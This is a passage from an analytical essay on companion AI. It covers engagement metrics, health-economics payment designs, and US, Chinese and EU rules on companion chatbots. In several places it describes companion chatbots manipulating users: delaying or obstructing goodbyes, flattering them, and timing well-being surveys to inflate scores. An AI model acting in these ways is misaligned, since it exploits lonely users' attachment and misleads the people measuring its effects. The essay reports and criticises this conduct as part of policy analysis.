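Making sessions as short as possible would be a mistake too. Features that make a reply harder to resist may also make it more valuable. If v rose steadily from 2 to 2.4 as p went from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.9, the user's benefit would rise from 10 with no moreishness to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, then fall. A companion's warmth may work like this, since it seems to provide much of the relief from loneliness and some of the pull.

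The model leaves out habit, so it may understate the problem for companions.

### Nine candidate metrics

Each of these metrics rewards something slightly different, and each has its own weakness.

| Metric | What it rewards | How a company could game it | What it costs to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Long conversations, worthwhile or not | Delay goodbyes | Almost nothing |
| Return visits | Usefulness, habit and attachment | Send messages saying that the companion misses the user | Almost nothing |
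| Rating just after a chat | Pleasure and agreement | Flatter users, or ask only after cheerful chats | Very little |
| Rating weeks later | Value that lasts | Ask only people who are still using the app | A short survey and a wait |
| Regret | Time that users think was well spent | Have the companion reassure them that it was | One question the next day |
| Gap between wanting and liking | Desire that doesn't outgrow enjoyment | Raise enjoyment with flattery | Repeated surveys of the same people |
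| Validated loneliness scale | Relief that lasts | Ask straight after a chat | Thousands of people and several months |
| Human contact | Time with other people | Nag users to go out, or count trivial contact | Diaries or phone data, and some loss of privacy |
| Leaving because the need was met | Solving the user's problem | Count every cancellation as a success | An exit question and a later check |

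A company could detect appeal that wears off, as the warm chatbot's did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, by asking users for ratings later. But it has to include people who stopped using the product in those ratings, as in the carry-over experiment.

Asking users about regret, with a question such as "Was last night's conversation worth the time?", comes closest to measuring their considered judgment directly. Their answers could distinguish the two versions with 14-reply sessions. However, people also regret things merely out of embarrassment, and they may not regret a habit they no longer notice.

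The gap between wanting and liking is better for comparing versions than for diagnosing individuals. In the same trial, even people who debated policy with a cold chatbot often came to like it less and want it more, so flagging everyone with this pattern would produce many false alarms.

A validated loneliness scale is a questionnaire that researchers have checked against other evidence of loneliness. The company should give it to users on an ordinary day, not right after a chat, because a chat brings a few minutes of relief whichever version the user has. It also needs a randomly assigned comparison group, because people who are unusually lonely at the start tend to score closer to average later even without any help (regression to the mean).

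A recent trial suggests that loneliness and human contact can change within weeks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use.

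Most of these participants (84%) used AI mainly for productivity. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. An assistant can apparently displace human contact even when users don't treat it as a friend, and a company that surveyed only users who have emotional conversations would miss this.

The participants knew they had given up AI, though, and some may have made a special effort to see people. The evidence on loneliness is also fairly weak, because chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time even if giving up AI made no difference. Giving up AI altogether is a much bigger change than switching between two versions of it, so a company comparing versions would probably need far more than 625 people.

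One metric is how many users leave because their need was met, which is the closest equivalent to a therapist discharging a client. In the company's logs, a user who left after making friends looks the same as one who left in disgust, so the company has to ask users why they are leaving and check on them a few months later. The metric suits a product that promises relief from loneliness, but not one that offers role-play.

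### What social platforms learned

Social media companies tried alternatives to engagement long before companion AI became popular. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from those attempts, based on a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

Short tests can be misleading even about engagement. When YouTube showed people fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook removed several measures of quality from the ranking of posts in the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

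Both results are encouraging for a company that wants a business reason to improve quality. But success in both cases meant that people used the platform more, and whether more use is a success is in dispute for companions. A user may also stay with a companion for two years because leaving feels like abandoning someone.

Most of the platforms at the workshop also surveyed users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Few people see these surveys, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, explaining about 4% of the variation. A companion company that trained on predicted regret could easily have the same problem.

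The wording of a survey also affects its results. Participants said people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and YouTube has used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a decision it already wants to make.

Changes to ranking hardly affected general well-being in these experiments, typically shifting it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and those who had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but well-being stayed the same.

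A companion company is more likely to detect a change by asking whether people stayed up later than they intended than by asking how satisfied they are with life. As one platform's representative put it, "a narrow scope works". The company should also look beyond the average, because an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks, but they often judge whole teams over six to twelve months by comparing users who received all of a team's changes with a holdout group who received none. A companion company could use both schedules, refusing to launch any version that increases users' next-day regret and judging its teams on users' loneliness and human contact at the end of the year.

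### Why the easy target wins

Adding a loneliness target won't change much if the company rewards minutes of use more reliably. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled employees who divide their effort between a task that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. Rewarding the easily measured task draws effort away from the other. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

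Suppose a product team has 100 days to divide between increasing the minutes users spend in the app and reducing their loneliness. Each day of work makes progress on one goal, and the company pays a $200 bonus whenever it measures that progress. Its records capture all progress on minutes, but its surveys detect progress on loneliness only half the time. A day spent on minutes therefore earns $200, while a day spent on loneliness earns $100 on average. A team that cares only about the bonus will spend all 100 days on minutes.

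The company could double the bonus for reducing loneliness, but then the team's pay would depend heavily on luck. Holmström and Milgrom show that it can be better to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure, and sometimes to pay a fixed salary instead. Removing minutes of use from the team's targets might therefore help users more than adding another survey.

This works only if the staff would put some effort into helping users without a bonus. It also assumes that the company's owners want lonely users to get better. If the owners want only the revenue from minutes, a team that spends all 100 days on minutes is doing what they want.

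### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI has described its goals in more detail than most companies. In August 2025 it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. This goal suits someone who wants to understand a lab result, but it is harder to apply to someone who came because they were lonely. OpenAI didn't explain how it finds out whether people have done what they came for.

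OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. The wider range is the better sign that they find it useful.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that this share of users came to 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same rate would mean at least 1.5 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026),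 published in February, gave no new rate.

The 0.15% is very uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and OpenAI's system detects 80% of these users but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would report 0.15%, and nearly half of the people it flagged would be false alarms. It would also miss a fifth of the real cases, especially people who never mention their attachment to the chatbot.

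OpenAI also tests how its models respond to such users. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6% between the August and October versions of GPT-5. Failures on the test therefore fell by 95%, while OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in real conversations. When clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o, they found 42% fewer undesirable replies. These figures have different baselines, but they suggest that the test score overstates the improvement.

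A language model graded the test against OpenAI's own policies. When clinicians judged replies to sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score near 100% can't mean that nearly all experts would approve of every reply.

Test scores can fall even when a later model does better in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that, on emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the test but better in early measurements of real use, and that OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the real-use improvement. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that the next model, GPT-5.2, scored higher on the test.

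In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a further improvement in how the model handles emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI trains it not to engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The company warns that the scores come from unusually difficult cases, so they don't show how often problems occur. A model can also improve on an earlier one without meeting anyone else's standard. The following month, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

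A measure of attachment to ChatGPT also leaves out harm to a user's other relationships. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a document that an employee gave to the New York Times. According to the document, about 15% of chats ask for life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the advice can inflame emotions. A user whose quarrel gets worse after such a chat may not be attached to ChatGPT, and may even have given the advice a thumbs-up.

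### Tests of the chatbot's replies

Outside researchers have built similar tests. INTIMA, which researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published in 2025, uses 368 prompts to check whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. All four models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. But a model could improve its score by becoming colder, and in the loneliness experiments a cold assistant gave people much less relief than a warm one.

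HumaneBench, released the same year by the group Building Humane Technology, tests each model under its normal instructions, under instructions to prioritize users' well-being, and under instructions to disregard it. Most models became harmful when told to disregard it. A good score under normal instructions is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in a companion app that gives it its own instructions.

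Tests of single replies also miss problems that build up slowly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a supportive reply may be appropriate on its own, but months of similar replies could encourage someone to withdraw from other people. They tested whether freely available language models could find signs of overreliance in donated conversations with AI companions. The models detected 12 of 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, though some behaviours came from too few users to be sure the result would hold for others. A company could use this method to look for recurring patterns across a user's whole history.

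Even a perfect test of a companion's replies wouldn't show how users are doing, so somebody also has to ask them. A companion might tell a man every night that he deserves human friends, and get a perfect score each time, while he stays at home for another year.

### Who should choose the goal?

Many people would object to a chatbot company deciding how they should live. Someone may prefer solitude, or have good reasons to avoid their family, and a companion that kept steering them towards human contact would be annoying and presumptuous. The company would also have to collect intimate information to know whether it was succeeding. Nguyen and colleagues avoid defining overreliance by intensity alone because someone would then have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

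One reply is to let users set the goal. When they sign up, the company could ask what they want from the app and how much time they would like to spend on it. One person might want to practise conversations before going on dates, and another might want an hour of role-play every evening. A month later, the company could ask users whether they got what they wanted, then compare versions of the app by the share who did. This fits the earlier definition of induced demand, which depends partly on how much people would choose in advance to use a companion.

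Few people use optional settings. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users change how the platform ranks posts, apart from choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Prompts help, and one platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more visible. But a company that relies on user goals still has to choose a default for users who don't set a goal, and they may include the people who most need a limit.

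Goals can also change for bad reasons. Someone who planned to spend twenty minutes a day might raise the limit to two hours after growing attached, perhaps because the companion suggested it. The company could reduce this risk by recording the original goal, letting people change it only outside a conversation, and asking them a week later whether they still agree with the change.

A company that leaves users without a goal still isn't neutral, because it needs some metric to decide which version to ship. If it uses minutes of use, it treats more time with the companion as better for everyone.

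## Which ways of paying would weaken the motive, and what can law add?

A company that earns nothing from an extra minute of conversation has less reason to encourage one. Health systems have tried paying clinicians in several ways that make extra care earn them little, and each has brought its own problem, such as neglect or the avoidance of difficult patients. A mixture of payments looks better than any single one, but somebody other than the user has to set it up, and most people who use companion AI buy it themselves or get it free. Law could partly make up for this, but American laws on companion AI so far mainly require notices and crisis procedures, which cost a company about the same however long its users talk.

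### Fixed payments and neglect

Capitation removes the reward for extra treatment but adds a reward for doing less. Johnson cites several studies in which doctors on capitation gave each patient less care, and others in which salaried doctors also did less when they had a reason to. *Risk-adjusted capitation payment for outpatient services in China's healthcare insurance* lists field evidence from several countries, including Ghana, where patients used fewer outpatient services after capitation began, and the United States, where patients made fewer outpatient visits but had more hospital stays. The American result suggests that some of the lost visits had been useful.

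Less care isn't always worse care, and the evidence on health is mixed. In *Effect of capitation payment method on health outcomes*, a study from Ghana, patients under capitation had roughly 45% lower odds of reporting better health. But *The Linkages Between Reimbursement and Prevention* describes research in which diabetes care improved most among family doctors paid mostly by capitation and least among those paid mostly by fees. In another study, doctors who got over three quarters of their pay from capitation were three times as likely to educate their patients. One possible reason is that a doctor on a fixed payment has less work when a patient stays well. But doctors who care about prevention may also prefer to be paid this way, which would produce the same pattern.

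A fixed payment also makes some patients unprofitable. If a clinic gets $500 a year for each patient, it gains from a patient who costs $100 and loses on one who costs $2,000. The health economist Newhouse describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and selection, because a provider that bears more of the cost has more reason to avoid both waste and costly patients. Payers can reduce the problem by paying more for people who are likely to need more care.

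A therapist on a fixed payment saves an hour by skipping a session, but a companion company on a fixed fee would have little reason to cut conversations short, because an hour of conversation cost Character.AI only a few cents. The expensive part of the service is the staff who review emergencies, answer complaints or put users in touch with a counsellor, so the company would have good reason to neglect users by spending less on those staff. It would also have the most reason to want users in crisis to leave, because they need the most help from staff.

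### Why a mixture might work better

*Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) made the classic argument for mixing payments. Medicare had recently begun to pay hospitals a fixed sum per stay, set by the diagnosis. In the paper's model, a doctor decides how much hospital care a patient gets by weighing the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit.

If Medicare reimburses the hospital for every cost, extra care costs the hospital nothing. The doctor keeps treating the patient until the patient has nothing more to gain, even if the last day in hospital costs $500 and is worth $5 to the patient. If Medicare pays a fixed sum instead, the hospital bears the whole cost of each extra day. The doctor then stops at the right point only if they value a dollar of patient benefit exactly as much as a dollar of profit. A doctor who cares more about profit stops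 too early.

Ellis and McGuire's solution is a smaller fixed sum plus a refund of some share, r, of the costs. If each unit of care costs c, the hospital now pays only (1 − r) · c for it. In the notation used earlier, where α is the weight on profit, the provider stops at:

B′(x) = α · (1 − r) · c

Care is efficient when the benefit of a little more care equals its cost, or B′(x) = c. Both equations hold when r = 1 − 1/α. A provider that weighs its profit twice as heavily as the client's benefit (α = 2) should therefore get half its costs back, and one that weighs them equally needs no refund.

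The earlier companion example shows what this would mean for software. After x minutes of talking in a day, another minute is worth 3 − 0.1x cents to the user and costs the company half a cent in computing. The two are equal at 25 minutes a day, which is the efficient length. The table shows what a company with an α of 2 would aim for.

| Payment | Profit from another minute | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
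| 1.5¢ of revenue per minute | +1.0¢ | 50 |
| Flat fee | −0.5¢ | 20 |
| Flat fee, with half of computing refunded | −0.25¢ | 25 |
| Flat fee, where each minute builds 1¢ of loyalty | +0.5¢ | 40 |
| The same, with half of computing refunded | +0.75¢ | 45 |

The refund helps when a company would otherwise provide too little. But if longer conversations also keep people subscribed, it makes overuse worse. Actual computing costs seem to be well below half a cent a minute, so most subscription companies are probably closer to the last two rows. Those companies need a payment that falls with heavy use rather than a refund.

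### Mixed payment in the laboratory

Nobody knows exactly how much care each patient in a real clinic should get, but experimenters can set the right amount for imaginary patients. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) asked 42 German medical students to choose how many services, from zero to ten, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. The students could see their own profit and the patient's benefit for every choice. To make the benefit matter, the researchers donated its monetary value to a charity that pays for cataract operations.

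The ideal number of services averaged five. Students who were paid per service gave 6.6 on average, while those paid a fixed amount per patient (capitation) gave 4.4, or 33% fewer. Few students pursued profit alone, since only 8% of choices maximized it.

Neither payment method was better for all patients. Patients who needed little care lost 15% of their possible benefit under fees and 7% under capitation. Those who needed a lot lost 6% under fees and 17% under capitation, though this second gap could be due to chance. If companions work similarly, paying by the minute would mostly waste the time of people who need only ten minutes of company, while a fixed fee would mostly give too little company to people who need much more.

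*The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians* (Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) then tested mixtures of fees and capitation in a similar experiment with 213 students, most not studying medicine. Each student in the main groups first worked under one of these alone, then under a mixture. The ideal number of services again averaged five. Payments are in the experiment's own currency.

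| Lump sum | Fee per service | Most profitable number | Average number chosen | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | 7.1 | 73% |
| 3.6 | 1.6 | 8 | 6.9 | 74% |
| 6.4 | 1.2 | 6 | 5.5 | 91% |
| 8.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.7 | 94% |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.7 | 80% |
| 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 78% |

The balanced mixtures did much better than either extreme. Replacing only a fifth of the fee with a lump sum barely changed what students did.

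Mixing is harder in practice than in the experiment. Brosig-Koch and colleagues knew that five services were best on average, so they could choose fees that made four or six the most profitable number. A health insurer paying for a companion would have to guess the right amount. Still, a mixture is sensible for a payer who doesn't know that amount, because it avoids the worst errors in both directions.

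### What trials in real clinics add

The strictest review of real clinics is much less conclusive. It comes from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence and grades how certain each finding is. In a search up to March 2019, *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings* found 27 studies that met its standards, including 12 randomized trials.

| Change in payment | Finding | Certainty |
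|---|---|---|
| Adding a bonus for performance | 27% more children immunized | Moderate |
| Raising an existing fee | 25% more children immunized | Moderate |
| Adding fees to another payment | 37% more services | Low |
| Fees instead of salary | More visits by patients who were well | Low |
| Fees instead of another payment | Effect on patients' health unknown | Very low |

The review doesn't contradict the evidence that fees influence doctors. It covered only care outside hospitals, so it left out the studies of caesareans and heart surgery. "Very low certainty" also means that researchers don't know the size of an effect, not that they found none. But the review does give reason to doubt that any particular payment design makes patients healthier.

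The firmest findings concern immunization, which, unlike relief from loneliness, is easy to count and nearly always worth doing. In one of the trials, the improvement disappeared once the bonuses stopped. A second Cochrane review covered 21 studies of payments to clinics instead of individual clinicians. It found that performance pay probably slightly improves the use of some tests and treatments.

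### Paying for results

A payer who wants people to get better could pay for that result. *Paying for prevention in clinical practice* describes the physician to the royal court of Siam, who around 1900 earned a fixed fee for every day the royal family was well. Few doctors work this way, the paper explains, because health depends on much besides medical care, and because a doctor who earns more when patients recover will prefer patients who were likely to recover anyway.

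The United States began a large test of the idea on July 5, 2026. Medicare's ten-year ACCESS model pays organizations that use technology to help patients with long-term conditions, including depression and anxiety. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, each patient fills in a standard questionnaire at the start, the PHQ-9 for depression or the GAD-7 for anxiety. Full payment depends on the share of patients who later improve by a minimum amount.

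For depression and anxiety, Medicare pays $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in an optional second year (Mondaq, *CMS ACCESS Model Update*). It withholds half until the 12 months are over, according to the accounting firm Moss Adams (2026). To receive the full amount, an organization needs at least 50% of its patients to meet their targets in the 2026–2027 period, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*.

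*‘The economics just don’t work’*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, takes its headline from one critic's verdict. That verdict is plausible for human therapists, because at $100 an hour, $180 pays for less than two hours a year. But the same amount could be generous for a chatbot that costs a few cents an hour. The rates therefore favour software, whether or not it works better. Nobody yet knows if it does, because the first patients won't complete their 12 months until July 2027.

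### Easy clients and flattering scores

Paying for results can reward the wrong company. Suppose one company treats 1,000 people with mild depression and another treats 1,000 people with severe depression.

| | Mild depression | Severe depression |
|---|---|---|
| Would improve without help | 500 | 200 |
| Improve with the service | 600 | 400 |
| Improve because of the service | 100 | 200 |
| Meets the 50% threshold | Yes | No |

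The second company does twice as much good but loses money, while the first could have met the threshold by doing nothing. CMS may randomly assign some applicants to a control group, which will help it judge the whole programme. But it pays each organization for the share of patients who improve, including those who would have improved anyway.

ACCESS also reduces the payment if patients get certain substitute services from other Medicare providers. This discourages an organization from collecting the money and leaving the work to others, as some of the American therapists on fixed payments may have done. But if the rule were applied to a companion, it would penalize the company when a user saw a human therapist.

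The choice of target also affects which clients a provider has reason to favor. NHS Talking Therapies, England's free service for depression and anxiety, counts clients as recovered if they start above the cut-off on at least one questionnaire and finish below it on both. On the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, the cut-off is 10. Someone with little anxiety who goes from 11 to 9 counts as recovered, while someone who goes from 25 to 12 does not. A provider whose income depended on recovery would therefore have a financial reason to concentrate on people like the first. The service also reports reliable improvement, which requires a drop of at least six points on the PHQ-9 and so would count the second person instead.

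A companion has unusual opportunities to influence the score. If it asks the questions itself, it can wait to ask them during a good week. The user may also be fond of it and want to please it, or may fear losing it if the scores are bad. An independent body should therefore ask the questions.

Even honest performance pay may weaken people's own motive to help. In another laboratory experiment, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that performance pay reduced both excessive and insufficient care and improved patients' average benefit, but also displaced some of the participants' own concern for patients. If that happens in companies, staff who used to fix a problem because it hurt users might start asking whether fixing it counts towards the target.

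### Germany's prescription apps

Germany has the longest record of paying for health apps on a national scale. Doctors have been able to prescribe approved apps since 2020, and the public health insurers pay for them. The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), counts 74 apps approved by the end of 2025. Only 14 had a proven benefit when they entered the scheme, and 16 were later removed for lack of one.

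Makers set their own price for the first year, which now averages €544. The negotiated prices that follow average €227 for each 90-day prescription. The price is the same however much a patient uses the app, so a maker gains from more prescriptions but not from longer sessions. The insurers say that marketing and online prescription services have increased demand for some apps, and they complain that makers help patients get repeat prescriptions. Insurers have an interest in saying this because they pay the bills, but the complaint fits the makers' incentive to increase prescriptions.

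From 2026, German law requires at least 20% of the price of a digital health application to depend on results, according to the industry association SPECTARIS (2025). At that minimum, about €45 of the average negotiated price would depend on results and €182 would not. Amended rules on measuring those results took effect on February 1, 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *Germany Changes Rules for Digital Health Applications* (2026).

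Insurers and makers, who rarely agree about prices, both oppose the change, saying it will add bureaucracy without producing any useful knowledge. They also point out that makers won't start delivering the data until April 15, 2027, more than 15 months after the price agreements had to include a payment for success. VDGH, another industry association, adds in *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026) that the data will be distorted because patients can choose whether to take part, and satisfied patients may be more willing to answer.

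Under a draft of the rules, makers would have to report patients' own assessment of their health, their satisfaction, and how long and how often they used the app. Reporting use is reasonable for an exercise programme that people tend to abandon, but for a companion it would make engagement a measure of success again.

### Who would pay for a companion?

Insurance makes these designs possible. As Ellis and McGuire (1993) point out in *Supply-Side and Demand-Side Cost Sharing in Health Care*, an insurer can set what the patient pays separately from what the provider receives. When someone buys a companion directly, a single price determines both.

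Suppose a user sets a limit of 30 minutes a day, and the company has to refund 5 cents for every minute beyond it. The company would want the user to stop on time, but the user would earn $3 an hour by carrying on. An insurer could avoid this by reducing its payment to the company instead of having the company refund the user.

An insurer can also bargain. The prices German insurers negotiate are on average 58% lower than those makers set themselves, although the two averages cover somewhat different apps. A lonely adult with a $10 subscription can't negotiate, demand the results of the company's experiments or check whether other users got better. They can only cancel, which becomes harder as they grow attached.

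Paying through insurers has limits, however. German insurers fought hard over prices but opposed the requirement to pay for results. Insurers also generally pay only for illness. ACCESS covers depression and anxiety but not loneliness, and participating organizations need a physician in charge of clinical quality. Few companion apps would qualify, and many of their users wouldn't either. An employer, a university or a local council could buy companions for people who are lonely but not ill, though employees may not want to confide in something their employer pays for.

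### Six designs for companion companies

A flat fee is the simplest way to pay for a companion. It removes the provider's direct reward for minutes of use but leaves the reward for users' attachment. A buyer could weaken that second reward by paying for a fixed period, such as three months, and basing renewal on users' later wellbeing instead of on how many are still active.

A usage cap limits the damage whatever the company's motive, but its effect depends on whether the company can sell a way around it. If a user can pay $2 to continue after an hour, the company gains by making the last few minutes of that hour exciting. A cap that users set in advance and can't lift during a conversation removes this incentive. Optional time limits reduced use in the phone experiment, though companion users could still move to another app.

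If a third party paid, the price per minute could fall as use grows. In the example above, an insurer could pay half a cent a minute for the first 30 minutes, just enough to cover computing, and nothing afterwards. A company that gained nothing from loyalty would aim for exactly 30 minutes, which is best for the user. If each minute also built a cent's worth of loyalty, the company would aim for 40, and the insurer would have to deduct half a cent for every minute after the thirtieth to bring the company's target back to 30. Only the company knows how much loyalty is worth, so the insurer would probably get the deduction wrong at first.

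Payment per completed programme suits a companion with a specific job, such as six weeks of practice at starting conversations. The company would earn, say, $60 when the user finishes and nothing for further chats. It would want people to finish quickly, so it might pass them too easily or discourage those likely to drop out from enrolling. It would also have a reason to suggest another programme. This method doesn't suit companions used as friends or fictional characters, because those users have no programme to complete.

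A public or non-profit provider has no shareholders to reward, and the one app in the farewell audit that never manipulated users came from a public benefit corporation. But the Dutch study by Douven and colleagues suggests that salaried staff can over-treat people too, and a public companion could do the same on a larger scale. The provider's managers might also cite minutes of use when asking for next year's budget. And a chatbot trained on users' approval could still learn to flatter them.

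A ban on adverts in emotional conversations would remove the most direct reward for prolonging them. It would cost a general assistant little, but would leave a dedicated companion app with almost no adverts. According to figures from its bankruptcy, Character.AI's revenue fell short of its computing costs by about 14 cents a month per user. Without adverts, the gap would have been 35 cents. Such a company would have to limit free use or push harder for subscriptions, which reward attachment.

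The ban would also require software to identify which conversations are emotional, and the company would profit whenever the software missed one. The company might even train its chatbot to change the subject so that it could show adverts. A simpler rule would allow adverts only during the first 20 minutes of each person's daily use, whatever they talk about. The company would still want people to return each day, but it would earn nothing from keeping them talking after the 20 minutes.

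### What companion laws require

Health systems also use measures other than payment. In a master's research report, *A Systematised Review of Policy Responses to Supplier-Induced Demand*, Mnguni (2024) found that researchers also discuss stricter monitoring of clinical guidelines, closer review by insurers, limits on capacity, and better information for patients. Such discussion is rare, and 19 of the 30 relevant studies didn't cover remedies at all.

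New York and California passed the first American laws specifically about companion AI in 2025. New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect that November. It requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours of continued use, a reminder that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

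California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis procedure. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Neither law does much about engagement. Character.AI's average user talked for about two hours a day, too little to trigger a three-hour reminder on a typical day. California's annual report covers crises but not hours of use or failed attempts to cut down. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

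Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, studied how the two laws came about. They conclude that existing law and bargaining with industry limited how far either state could go in regulating emotional addiction, especially among adults. They also question the assumption behind disclosure, that people who know the facts will protect themselves. Because a companion influences its users over many conversations, they recommend continuing protection and "protective friction" instead of a single notice.

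China's internet regulator proposed more direct rules in December 2025. Its draft would ban companies from designing human-like AI services with the aim of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and ban emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave. The rule on leaving is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and count how often it tries to keep the user from leaving. The rule about a company's aims is harder to enforce, because a chatbot can start discouraging users from leaving without anyone intending it.

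The European Union's AI Act avoids that difficulty by covering effects as well as aims. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But a farewell that keeps somebody talking for another 80 seconds would be hard to count as "significant harm", even if it happens every night.

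### Law as a price on inducement

Economists often treat a legal penalty as a price. If ℓ is the legal cost a company expects from each extra minute of use, and m is its profit from that minute before legal costs, the earlier formula becomes:

B′(x) = −α · (m − ℓ)

When α is 1 and the company earns 1 cent a minute, it aims for 40 minutes. An expected legal cost of 1 cent a minute would bring the target back to 30. A cost that doesn't depend on use, such as $100,000 a year for lawyers and reports, would leave it at 40. Most of the American duties above impose this fixed kind of cost. They may prevent deaths, which matters more than reducing use, but they barely change what a company gains from keeping people talking.

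Lawsuits could come closer to weakening the motive, because damages can depend on the harm a design causes. Two American cases, each brought after a teenager's suicide, have drawn the most attention. *Garcia v. Character.AI* concerns what Xin and colleagues call predatory design, and *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns failures of safety protection. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Garcia's main product-defect claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault.

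Verdicts about social media may be a better guide to how courts would treat ordinary overuse. The $6 million verdict against Meta and Google is trivial for companies of that size, but thousands of similar verdicts wouldn't be. In Europe, a new product liability directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognized psychological harm as damage.

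Three things keep the expected cost low. First, most cases that reach court involve catastrophic harm. If a million people each lose half an hour of sleep, the total harm may be greater than in a few severe cases, but none of the million has a claim worth a lawyer's time.

Second, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a manipulative feature earns $2 million a year and carries a 5% annual chance of a $50 million judgment. The expected cost is $2.5 million a year, so the company should drop the feature. But if the company is worth only $32 million, roughly the winning bid for Character.AI's app, its expected loss is at most $1.6 million, and the feature is still profitable. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full $50 million would charge more or demand a safer design.

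Third, liability can discourage companies from looking for harm. The best evidence of dependence would come from a company's own experiments, but a plaintiff's lawyer can later demand the results. A company may therefore be safest never asking users whether they wish they could stop. Legislators could counter this by requiring large companion AI companies to run such experiments and report the results, and by treating a company that acted promptly on evidence of harm more leniently than one that avoided looking for it.
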